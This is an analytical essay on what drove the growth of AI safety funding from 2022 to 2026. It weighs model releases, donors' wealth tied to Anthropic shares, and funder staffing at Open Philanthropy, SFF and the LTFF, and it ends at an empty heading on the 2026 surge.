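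Her estimate assumes that both companies list, that their shares keep their value and that people use their money as they have said they intend to. Only Anthropic has listed so far, and its share price fell about 10%, from $97.17 to $87.64, in the two trading days after its debut. The assumed annual spending rate of 10% is also generous, since the usual minimum for foundations is 5%. At that rate, annual giving would be $18.5 billion.

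Ransohoff's overall total isn't implausible if the pledges hold. At the IPO price, the company's new Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the matching shares are worth about $136 billion by TechCrunch's method. The co-founders' pledges bring this to $248 billion, about two thirds of her estimate, before counting OpenAI. These categories may not match hers exactly.

The share of this that will go to AI safety is much harder to estimate. If it were 2% of the projected $37 billion a year, the field would receive $740 million a year, more than all the funders on Manifund's list combined gave in 2025. But Anthropic's own large commitments have so far mostly been for work outside the usual definition of AI safety. The company has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the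 San Francisco Bay Area.

The Public Benefit Fund could become the largest source of all, because Anthropic has given it 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might donate to nonprofits or make payments to particular groups of people, according to The Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). It gave labour market disruption as an example of a problem that may need a bolder response, but has not said how much will go to reducing catastrophic risks. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said that the fund has no obligation to give anything away because it is a limited liability company, and that Anthropic could take the money back.

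### Conflicts of interest

A funder that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company does well, while also paying people to find faults in its models or campaign for stricter rules. It might therefore avoid grants that could hurt the company, perhaps without realising it. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The lack of a grant is weak evidence for this, because a funder with no shares might also turn PauseAI US down if it doubted that the campaign would work.

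Personal ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic make the suspicion harder to dismiss. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of that policy, which recommended that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer reported that Karnofsky acknowledged Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

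Potential recipients differ on whether to accept money from AI companies and their staff. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Refusing such money protects a group's independence from the companies but could leave it more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

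Tallinn's grants are evidence against the simplest form of the worry, because he has invested in Anthropic and still supported work that could restrict its business. His priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. In its 2025 round, SFF also recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations that Transformer expects to receive little from sales of Anthropic shares.

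The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, since much of its wealth depends on the value of a company whose models its grantees may need to criticise. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, made a broader objection to company philanthropy in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* by Gamboa (2026). She argued that the public should define AI companies' altruistic mandate, rather than the companies themselves.

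Donations from Anthropic's employees could reinforce a narrow set of ideas even if nobody had a financial interest, because many of the employees share a worldview with the staff of the organisations that monitor the company. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected the label and described Anthropic's donors as a group of individuals whose future giving he could not predict. New donors would make funding more diverse only if they made their own judgements. If many of them followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations, the number of donors would grow much faster than the number of people choosing the grants.

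Moskovitz and Tuna no longer expect to profit personally from their Anthropic stake, which they transferred to a nonprofit. But if the nonprofit eventually makes grants they support, a higher share price still leaves more money for causes they care about. Coefficient Giving went further in a policy it announced on 22 October 2026. By default, it and Good Ventures will donate all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The donations are meant to keep their AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies the policies would affect.

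Coefficient Giving expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to Manifund's summary of the malaria charity's account. The policy still leaves Coefficient Giving some reason to favour these companies, because it also funds global health and may want the malaria charity's shares to rise. It is also unclear whether the policy applies to the Anthropic stake that the couple had already moved. But gains on the investments it does cover will pay for mosquito nets rather than AI safety grants.

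## The case that funders' strategy and staffing set the pace

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had enough money in 2023 and 2024 to fund far more AI safety work than they did. Open Philanthropy's leaders have mostly blamed the slow growth in funding on their own organisation, saying that they had hired very few people who could judge technical research and doubted that such research was achieving much. Most of the evidence for this comes from the funder's own statements, some in job advertisements, but its hiring record and calls for applications provide a partial check.

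### The pause and the higher bar

In November 2022, as FTX was failing, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and related community-building. It honored existing commitments and still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, hoped to have more clarity within a month or so. The pause ended early in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's March 2024 review.

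Staff used this time to work out a new cost-effectiveness bar. They ranked nearly all of the portfolio's grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from funders linked to FTX, by asking which of any two grants they would choose if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and, for each tier, compared a sustainable yearly budget with the cost of funding that tier and everything above it.

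Under the resulting guidance, Open Philanthropy would fund tiers 1 to 4, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as a quick investigation. About 40% of the money it had granted in those 18 months would have ranked in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable estimate of the share that would still get funding.

With the same applicants, this bar would have cut spending nearly in half. Karnofsky nevertheless expected spending to stay level or rise, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. Level spending would have required a pool of projects about 1.8 times as large (1 ÷ 0.55), with a similar mix of quality. Under his budget guidance, spending could also roughly double before reaching a rate that would use up the available capital within 20 years, so the bar did not reflect an immediate shortage of money.

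In May 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) listed hiring and a review of the split between portfolios among the year's plans. The review ended with a decision to keep the higher bar while aiming to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if staff could find enough good grants. If the supply of such grants kept growing by about 50% a year, it would double in less than two years, even with the bar unchanged.

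The full version of the review on Coefficient Giving's website explains part of the reasoning. Where Open Philanthropy lacked clear data, it assumed that the returns to funding were logarithmic, so that halving a field's total funding would double the value of an extra dollar. It had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. When the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy's forecast of future funding fell by more than half, which under this assumption made each extra dollar more than twice as valuable.

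Berger wrote that the rapid AI advances of the previous two years had raised his own estimate of how much AI would change the world, though some of his colleagues had already expected such breakthroughs. Model releases therefore also contributed to the aim of doubling, but they did not lead to a quick increase in grants. The review described the 2023 expansion as "more about staffing than funding".

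### A shortage of technical grantmakers

A funder's yearly spending depends on the lowest of three limits: its budget, the total cost of the projects that meet its standards, and the amount of funding its staff have time to investigate. A funder with a $100 million budget and $80 million of good projects available would spend only $45 million a year if it had three grantmakers who could each handle $15 million. Spending would stay the same if the budget doubled, or if a new AI model made research more productive and raised the total for good projects to $120 million. Hiring two more grantmakers would raise spending to $75 million.

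Until October 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on technical AI safety grants. The capacity-building team had eight people, and the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five each. Cotra had started making grants only weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and she spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX money. She avoided opening a general call for applications because she could not have kept up with the responses. She thought her programme's spending could easily double or more with more staff.

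Her first colleague, Max Nadeau, joined in mid-October 2023, and Open Philanthropy published its two calls on AI agents and the effects of language models about a month later. Open Philanthropy cited recent AI progress as the reason for the calls, but the timing suggests it also had to wait until someone could handle the applications.

The programme had once been larger. By about 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead ran a team of three with part-time help from Asya Bergal. All three full-time members left for other jobs in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, with nobody in overall charge. Open Philanthropy was still rebuilding the programme the following year, when ChatGPT made AI risk a mainstream subject.

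However, the number of staff does not explain spending by itself. Cotra noted that technical giving was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, although fewer people were working on it. Coefficient Giving reports that grantmaking across the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff only doubled. Each staff member therefore handled at least 3.5 times as much money on average. A busy grantmaker can make larger grants or renew familiar ones with less investigation. The limit on staff time was flexible, at least for a while, though Berger believed the shortage had made Open Philanthropy miss opportunities.

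Open Philanthropy's staff shortage was partly its own choice. In *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session about a hiring round for more than 20 roles, staff explained why they had not hired sooner. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, had put off hiring because his strategy kept changing and he did not want to recruit people for jobs that might disappear. By the time of the session, he considered the delay a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021. His team was constantly turning down opportunities because it lacked time.

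Technical grantmakers were harder to find because many people with the right knowledge preferred to do research themselves. Open Philanthropy also did not try to compete with technology companies on pay, aiming instead for the 75th percentile in a salary survey of large foundations. One questioner pointed out that some nonprofits paid technical AI safety researchers up to about $400,000, and staff agreed that these jobs were realistic alternatives for the people they wanted to hire. Open Philanthropy had moderately raised the advertised pay for technical roles and planned a separate pay scale.

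Cotra was an awkward fit for the job. She told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, that the job had been like having "a little startup" to which the organisation gave money but not necessarily much attention. She had spent most of her earlier years there on research and liked to get to the bottom of an argument, which grantmaking rarely allowed. She later took a sabbatical.

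In 2024 Cotra decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that AI would transform the world within a few years. Open Philanthropy searched externally for a senior replacement with extensive technical experience but didn't find one. Peter Favaloro took over the technical portfolio in late 2024 and built a team with several junior hires. Berger had warned that March that Open Philanthropy's new hires might be too junior.

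Funders also competed with AI companies for staff. By 2026, Coefficient Giving was recruiting people who could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company, and who thought they might do as much good there. This complicates the case that model releases raise funding. A successful release can make donors more willing to give, but it also makes AI companies richer and better able to hire the people a foundation needs to evaluate research, which can make it harder for the foundation to find good grants.

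### The critics and the supply of good projects

Some readers of the March 2024 review thought doubling spending was far too cautious. One commenter estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would bring it to at most $300 million. If its donors had more than $20 billion to give in total, that would be under 2% a year. The commenter added that many people who had studied the question expected AI to match human abilities within ten years, and some within five, so money saved for later could arrive too late to be useful.

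The disagreement was partly about how long the money should last. Karnofsky's guidance used 20 to 50 years. At a 5% return after inflation, a funder that shortened its plan from 20 years to ten after seeing a surprising AI model could spend about 60% more each year from the same assets.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the main obstacle was a lack of grantmakers, and asked people who wanted faster growth to encourage applications for its jobs. Another commenter pointed out that the organisation could also give away more money per hour of staff time. It could have done this by making bigger grants or checking them less carefully. But it had said in its review that it did not want to increase the budget by accepting less cost-effective grants, at least for now, and that it wanted to avoid the rashness of the FTX years.

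Before his team opened its call for applications, Favaloro responded to a complaint that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time technical grantmaker. He agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back technical grants too much over the previous year or two. Difficulty in hiring was one cause. But when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

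His surprise is evidence against the simplest version of the staffing explanation. If good projects were scarce, new grantmakers would soon have run out of things to fund. However, understaffing could have caused the scarcity. According to Coefficient Giving, many of the best grants had required staff to recruit a founder or help create an organisation first. In 2023 Cotra had a higher bar for new organisations than for academic research or career grants, partly because senior staff had not had time to settle a policy on new organisations.

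Another critic, who had run an AI policy advocacy group, questioned the experience of the people already making grants. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies of the grantmakers at five major AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the LTFF, and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He thought this explained why the funders lacked practices that are normal elsewhere, such as publishing a scoring system so that applicants know how they will be judged.

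A census of past jobs cannot show whether the grantmakers chose well, and its compiler had a stake in how these funders treated groups like his. Experience at a hospital foundation might have helped with the slow procedures that took up so much of the technical staff's time, though it would not have prepared someone to judge research on language models. The funders seem to have recruited from a narrower group than the work required.

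### Berger's admission

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's technical spending the previous year had been "too slow". He attributed this to difficulty making qualified senior hires and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He thought the organisation had not revised its view of technical research fast enough as AI progress changed what that research could achieve. He wrote that it was now trying to catch up.

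Berger's admission carries more weight than the earlier remarks about staff shortages because he was criticising decisions made during his own time as chief executive, while many of those remarks came from people trying to fill jobs. He gave a similar account of information security, meaning work to prevent the theft of AI models. Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early, but in recent years no one on the staff had been clearly responsible for it. He did not say how much each of the two reasons contributed to the slow technical spending.

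The hiring problem supports the staffing explanation. A technical programme with plenty of money had too few senior staff in 2024, and Berger says it spent less as a result. The second reason, disappointment with past grants, is harder to classify. It is a judgement about strategy, but it became outdated because AI models improved. Research that had produced little with weaker models could now test predictions about deception, self-preservation and the limits of human oversight on real systems.

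Berger's second reason is therefore compatible with a delayed effect of model releases. Each stronger model raised the value of technical research, but Open Philanthropy kept using its old estimate for some time. When its leaders revised the estimate, they responded to several years of progress at once. A sudden increase in grants in 2025 could be a late response to GPT-4 and its successors, even if no single release prompted it.

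Berger's own views changed slowly too. He had spent most of his career there on global health and other near-term causes, and at first doubted that AI risk work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the March 2026 letter published by Coefficient Giving, he wrote that for several years he had half expected AI progress to slow. It did not, and he came to see continued rapid progress as the default. Colleagues who had expected very capable AI to arrive soon had made better predictions than he had.

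The two reasons could also have reinforced each other. A funder disappointed with a field has little reason to pay a lot to hire a senior specialist in it, and without one it is less likely to notice that the field has improved. Cotra had seen the change by October 2023, when she wrote that AI advances were quickly changing which research projects were feasible. Most of her grants, she wrote, had gone to groups founded since 2021 or to research that had only recently become practical. But she had one new colleague and was still working out a strategy.

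### The 2025 expansion

Favaloro's team had a request for proposals open by the time Berger published his admission. The request listed the team's priority research directions. Through it, the team aimed to allocate at least $40 million over the next few months, about 80% of what Berger said Open Philanthropy had committed to technical research in all of 2024.

Coefficient Giving credits the request with helping to more than triple its technical giving in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants, so the average grant was less than $785,000. The increase over 2024 was nearly three times the request's $40 million minimum, but Coefficient Giving does not say how much of the money was awarded through the request. Some may have gone to renewals and other grants that it would have made without the request.

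Open Philanthropy also changed how it approved grants under the request so that the team could move faster. Under the usual process, busy senior leaders had to sign off on each grant. One governance grantmaker said this also slowed the earlier steps, because junior staff spent longer on investigations than they wanted to, trying to answer every question a senior colleague might ask. By then, the organisation was making low-risk technical grants much faster and with less work. In May 2026 the grantmaker added that the original description of a slow organisation was no longer accurate.

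A faster process can raise spending without any new employees. If each investigation takes 40 hours instead of 60, the same person can complete 50% more investigations. The team had also grown, although it is unclear by how much. Open Philanthropy as a whole expanded from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, but those totals include staff in every cause and in support roles, so they are a poor guide to how many people could judge technical proposals.

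Favaloro's finding that few excellent projects were ready is hard to reconcile with more than 200 technical grants in a year. The open call may have reached researchers his colleagues had not known about, which would support the staffing explanation. Better models may have made more projects worthwhile, which would support the release explanation. Or the team may have accepted some grants that it would earlier have considered good but not excellent. Coefficient Giving favours the release explanation. It adds that by early 2025 the main obstacle to progress had shifted from a lack of useful research approaches to a lack of money and talent, and that the open call supplied the money.

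Early in 2025 the organisation also set a goal of preparing to act quickly if transformative AI arrived within a few years, but this change came too late to explain much of the increase. Claire Zabel took charge of the work, and in March 2026 she was still building a team and sorting through possible projects.

Staff time remained scarce that spring, although Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Grantmakers had to choose between making larger grants to existing organisations and helping to start new ones, which took far more work per dollar at first. Berger warned that AI giving might therefore not rise dramatically in 2026. He planned to hire about 70 people across the organisation that year and was considering higher pay. Coefficient Giving later allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026, which suggests his warning was too cautious, but he would have had little reason to give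 it if money had been the only limit.

### Grants that Good Ventures would not make

Even with enough money and staff, Open Philanthropy could not fund a project that its donors did not want to support. Moskovitz and Tuna had become more involved in its decisions by early 2024, and from that year Good Ventures declined to fund some areas of work, so a project could meet the staff's standards and still receive nothing from Good Ventures.

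In its October 2025 appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it sometimes found outstanding projects that Good Ventures chose not to fund. It gave the example of conservative groups that might do useful and influential work on AI policy. The boundaries of what Good Ventures would fund had shifted gradually, which made them harder for applicants to predict.

The appeal does not explain why Good Ventures made these choices. Reputation may have played a part. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy faced growing pressure from people who disagreed with its work, and that it had to be much more cautious than many of its grantees because so many projects depended on it. A grant to a controversial group could damage all of them. But she was describing the organisation's general caution, not any specific decision by Good Ventures.

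Groups excluded from Good Ventures' scope had to find other donors in a field where one couple supplied most of the money. Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend these groups to the wealthy individuals they advised. Those recommendations were one reason Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate comes from a fundraising appeal and also covers benefits unrelated to the exclusions, so it is only a rough guide to how much good the exclusions prevented.

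Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income. Policy groups in particular can lose influence if they seem to depend on one donor. If a group caps Good Ventures at just under half its budget, a $300,000 gift from another donor lets Good Ventures give almost $300,000 more. Without that gift, the cap prevents the extra grant even if Good Ventures is willing to make it and a grantmaker has time to approve it.

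Berger pointed out in 2025 that as outside donors became more important, Open Philanthropy's grants became a weaker guide to what its staff considered best. These donors had their own causes and restrictions, so staff could not simply move the donors' money to the strongest applicant. A change in the mix of grants might therefore reflect a donor's preferences rather than a new strategy.

### The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund

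Open Philanthropy had donors willing to give more but too few staff to choose grants. The LTFF was short of both donations and staff. The fund appealed for donations in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when public interest in AI risk was growing rapidly. That interest did not produce a stable group of donors. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the fund that year equalled about 46% of what the LTFF granted.

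The fund's later decline came from making fewer grants. Its database lists 80% to 90% fewer grants for 2025 than for a usual year, but the average grant was about $58,000, up from about $37,000 between January 2022 and April 2023. A lack of donations could have caused this, but so could a lack of people to read applications, since a small grant can take nearly as long to evaluate as a larger one.

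The LTFF's late payout reports and database entries suggest that it had a staffing problem. The fund also drew on some of the same people as Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. Bergal, who co-wrote the LTFF's payout report for 2022 and early 2023, had handled smaller technical grants at Open Philanthropy before moving full-time to its capacity-building team.

The stress of the job may have put people off. In *AMA*, one participant described grantmaking as unusually stressful because grantmakers had to reject people they knew, make hard choices with little feedback and deal with applicants who had strong reasons to manipulate them. Cotra said she felt much of the same stress at Open Philanthropy, though she had found research more stressful.

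Open Philanthropy could respond to a staff shortage by raising pay and hiring more people. A small fund that relies on donations has to pay for evaluators before it can promise quicker decisions, and donors may hesitate to support a fund that is slow to spend their money. Some donors may also have assumed that Open Philanthropy would fund the best applicants anyway. The LTFF's public accounts don't show whether it ran short of staff or money first, but it gave away less than a fifth as much in 2025 as in 2023, while AI models were improving quickly and Open Philanthropy's grants were rising sharply.

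## Testing the three explanations against the dates

AI safety giving changed, or notably did not change, at six points between November 2022 and the end of 2025. In the table, "yes" means that someone who believed the explanation and knew only what had happened by then would have expected the outcome.

| Turning point | Model releases | Donors' wealth | Strategy and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy pauses new commitments, November 2022 | No | Yes | Partly |
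| Open Philanthropy's grants barely rise, 2023 | No | Partly | Yes |
| SFF's giving jumps, 2023 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Open Philanthropy changes its technical team, late 2024 | Partly | No | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy's commitments double, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SFF's giving stays roughly level, 2023 to 2025 | No | No | Partly |

Open Philanthropy's pause began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. The pause was a strategic decision, but the loss of the FTX fortune forced it. Open Philanthropy's own assets also fell by roughly half that year.

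If model releases increased funding after the usual two to nine months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 should have raised Open Philanthropy's commitments by the end of 2023. But its technical grants grew only from about $25 million to perhaps $32 million. It is unclear what effect wealth should have had that year, because the organisation's assets had only partly recovered. The shortage of staff fits better, since only one person focused mainly on technical grants until October.

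The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) faced the same releases and the same collapse, but gave much more in 2023 than in 2022. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its two rounds in 2022 distributed about $18 million, and the two in 2023 distributed $42.3 million. Without the Lightspeed grants, the 2023 total was $32.7 million, still an increase of 81%. SFF also publishes an estimate before each round, which serves as a rough budget.

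| Round | Advance estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $5m–$10m | $8.1m |
| Second half of 2022 | $8m | $10m |
| First half of 2023 | $10m | $21m |
| Second half of 2023 | $9m–$21m | $21.3m, including $9.6m from Lightspeed |
| 2024 main round | $5m–$15m | $19.9m |
| 2026 main round | $14m–$28m | $63.1m |

In its first round after ChatGPT's release, SFF distributed more than twice what it had expected. The largest grant, $3,247,000, went to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). That fits the release explanation, but other things had changed too. The Future of Life Institute was a Funder in this round alongside Tallinn, and some applicants had lost FTX money. Ought, which had received $5 million from FTX's Future Fund, got $358,000 from SFF.

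SFF could also grow faster than Open Philanthropy because doubling its money doesn't double the work. The same Recommenders' estimates can guide the distribution of $10 million or $21 million, whereas Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had to investigate each new grant.

Grants rose after Peter Favaloro took over the technical portfolio in late 2024, which is consistent with the staffing explanation. Berger reported that in March 2025 Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, also took over responsibility for AI, in addition to biosecurity, which she already oversaw. But AI progress may have helped create the vacancy that Favaloro filled, because Ajeya Cotra gave up the portfolio to concentrate on that progress.

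All three explanations allow for the doubling in 2025, so that row of the table is the least useful for distinguishing between them. The strategy explanation has one advantage, because Open Philanthropy had announced in March 2024 that it aimed to double, so the plan was not a response to the 2025 releases.

SFF's giving stayed level from 2023 to 2025, while models improved faster, ether recovered and Anthropic's value multiplied. This counts against both the release and the wealth explanations. Good applicants were not scarce. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), a blogger who had served as a Recommender wrote that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found an abundance in 2024 and saw even more good ones in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the evaluators could support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025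 S-Process Round* (2025) lists worthwhile grants beyond the money Tallinn had provided. The limit in 2025 was how much Tallinn chose to give, which counts as strategy only in a loose sense and had nothing to do with a shortage of staff.

The strategy and staffing column looks strong partly because funders change their plans and staff often, so it is easy to find such a change near any turning point after the fact. Plans published in advance are better evidence. Open Philanthropy met its published aim of doubling, at least for AI, but its forecast for 2026 was far too low.

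### Why an event study fails

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a share price. They compare the share's returns just before and just after the news, and often average the result over many similar events. For AI safety, a researcher could total the grants made in the six months before each model release, subtract that from the total for the six months after, and average the differences across releases. The method works best when the event is a surprise, the response is fast and nothing else important happens during the period being compared.

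A payment date is weak evidence of which model, if any, prompted a grant, because releases come too close together. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. The lead would typically change between one and six times in the two to nine months between a first conversation and a payment.

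The method could show no effect even if releases caused all the growth. Suppose each release leads to $8 million in extra grants, paid at $1 million a month for eight months, starting two months after the release. With a release every seven weeks, about five releases are producing extra grants at any time, so the funder gives an extra $5 million every month. Grants are then the same in the six months before any release as in the six months after it, so the average difference is zero, even though the funder would give $60 million less a year without the releases.

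Steady growth creates the opposite error by making releases appear to raise grants when they had no effect. If a funder's grants grow steadily and double every year for reasons unrelated to AI models, any six-month period will contain about 41% more money than the six months before it. Grants would therefore be 41% higher in the six months after a release, but the same would be true of a date picked at random. A researcher could subtract the trend, but if the releases had caused the trend, that would remove the effect under study.

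A single grant can also dominate a month's total. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed $324.3 million for 2025, an average of $27 million a month. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving that November, according to Smith. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. If the database dated the grant to the last week of the month, an event study would attribute it to the new model, even though staff had almost certainly begun investigating the grant before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model.

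The public records are also too incomplete for monthly comparisons. By mid-October 2026, the two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund tracks listed $286.9 million in grants for that year. Coefficient Giving says it committed more than that in August alone. A comparison based on the database would therefore miss the largest known increase in the field's history.

ChatGPT is the easiest release to isolate from other models, because nothing comparable came out in the months before it, but it appeared in the same month as FTX's collapse and Open Philanthropy's pause. Comparing Open Philanthropy's commitments before and after the release could make it look as if ChatGPT reduced AI safety funding, when the drop came from a decision made earlier that month. Extending the comparison past the pause doesn't help much, because it would also capture any effect of GPT-4, which was released in March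 2023.

Comparing AI grants with biosecurity grants could separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of FTX's collapse. The Future Fund had also supported pandemic prevention, so its collapse left a gap in both fields, while ChatGPT mattered much more directly to AI. If Open Philanthropy's AI approvals rose faster than its biosecurity approvals in 2023, that would be some evidence of a ChatGPT effect. The test would need monthly data on approvals for both causes and a correction for the very different numbers of staff working on each.

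### Splitting the 2025 increase

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) increased its AI commitments for technical research, security and field-building from $168 million to $351 million in 2025, a factor of 2.09. It reports that its total giving grew by over 50%. If total giving grew by exactly 50%, AI's share of it grew by a factor of 2.09 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.39.

The amount credited to each factor depends on which one changes first in the calculation. Raising the 2024 figure by 50% gives $252 million, which credits $84 million of the increase to the larger budget and the remaining $99 million to AI's larger share. If AI's share rises first, AI funding reaches $234 million, and the budget then gets credit for $117 million. Neither order is more correct. Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn the multiplication into a sum:

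ln 2.09 = ln 1.5 + ln 1.39, or 0.737 ≈ 0.405 + 0.332

| Calculation | Growth in total giving | AI's larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Budget changes first | 46% | 54% |
| AI's share changes first | 64% | 36% |
| Logarithms | 55% | 45% |

By the logarithmic method, budget growth accounts for about 55% of the rise. If total giving grew by 60%, which "over 50%" would allow, budget growth would account for 64%. Both estimates assume that the AI figures and the total count money in the same way, but one could record commitments and the other payments.

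The split doesn't show what caused either part. AI grants are part of total giving, so their growth also raised the total. If the total rose from about $667 million to $1 billion, AI grants made up $183 million of the $333 million increase, and everything else grew by about 30%. If AI grants had also grown by 30%, they would have risen by about $50 million, little more than a quarter of their actual increase. Moskovitz and Tuna may have approved a larger total because they wanted to spend more on AI, in which case concern about AI caused much of the "budget" part too.

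AI's larger share also has several possible causes. The donors may have become more worried, the new team may have found more projects, or outside donors interested in AI may have supplied more of the money. Outside donors gave roughly $100 million in 2024, which Berger's figure puts at about 15% of the total. That implies a total near $670 million, down from more than $750 million in 2023, so some of the budget growth in 2025 was a recovery from a low year.

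Coefficient Giving's smaller biosecurity programme grew from $30 million in grants in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, a factor of 2.17, which was slightly more than its AI programme grew. Something common to both programmes probably contributed, such as Oehlsen's leadership or a larger budget for catastrophic risks. But AI progress could also have raised biosecurity spending, because the organisation worried that new models would help people make biological weapons.

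### One cause behind all three explanations

AI progress can simultaneously raise donors' concern, make safety research more productive and increase the value of technology shares, and each of these can lead to more grants. AI progress can also change a funder's staff, as Cotra's move suggests. The three explanations therefore partly describe different ways the same cause can increase grants, and finding that one of them mattered doesn't rule out the others.

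Better statistics would not fully solve this. Suppose an economist had monthly figures for grants, AI capabilities and donors' assets, and compared months in which assets were the same. If a successful model made a donor richer and the donor gave more as a result, the comparison would miss that effect of the model. If the economist ignored assets instead, they could mistake extra giving for an effect of AI progress when lower interest rates had raised share prices and made donors richer.

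Periods when AI progress and donors' wealth move in opposite directions are more informative, and 2022 is the best example. Open Philanthropy's assets fell sharply in the year ChatGPT was released, but it kept its grants roughly level and planned to double them later. That suggests concern about AI, or the gap left by FTX, could outweigh a large financial loss when donors planned their giving, but that neither could raise spending quickly.

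By late 2025 the couple's wealth was not limiting their grants. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, under 3% of the roughly $21 billion that Moskovitz and the couple's foundation held. At a 5% return, that $21 billion would have earned about $1.05 billion in a year, so they could have given considerably more without reducing it. Further gains might still have made them more comfortable with a larger budget.

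A fall in AI share prices could provide another test. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Chen, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One person he consulted would have guessed above 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could reduce the field's funding even if neither donor became less worried. But a crash would probably also change people's expectations about AI progress, and another commenter suggested that safety funding might matter much less then. If grants fell after a crash, it would again be hard to tell whether the donors' losses or the changed expectations were responsible.

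### Did funders get used to new models?

Open Philanthropy's clearest response to GPT-4 was its two calls for proposals in November 2023, which came slowly and led to only $27 million in grants. In 2025 its AI commitments rose by $183 million. This larger increase seems to rule out the idea that the organisation had become less responsive to new models.

However, four of the eight reference releases came in 2025, compared with one in 2023. If GPT-4 had led to $27 million in grants and each of the 2025 releases to $20 million, the yearly response would have almost tripled, to $80 million, even though each release led to less money. So annual totals can't show whether the response to a typical release was growing or shrinking.

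A delayed response can also look like a weakening one. If the response is delayed, the missing money will arrive once staff have revised their views or hired enough people, whereas a weakening response means that later releases will lead to less funding however long one waits. Berger's admission that spending was slow supports a delay, as does his account in the March 2026 letter of how gradually his own views changed.

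The same letter gives a reason to doubt that famous releases are good markers. Berger thought there had perhaps been a lull in AI progress in mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. He was more impressed by Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came later. A donor who had expected more from GPT-5 might have become less worried after trying it. An analysis that assumed every major release made donors more worried would then get the direction of GPT-5's effect wrong.

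Tallinn's grants nearly doubled in 2023 and then grew much more slowly. This could mean that later models affected him less. But he had been worried about AI for many years, and may have stayed just as concerned while seeing no reason to give more. Yearly records of his risk estimates would help separate these possibilities, since rising estimates alongside level grants would mean that he was giving less in response to the same amount of worry.

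### The surge of 2026

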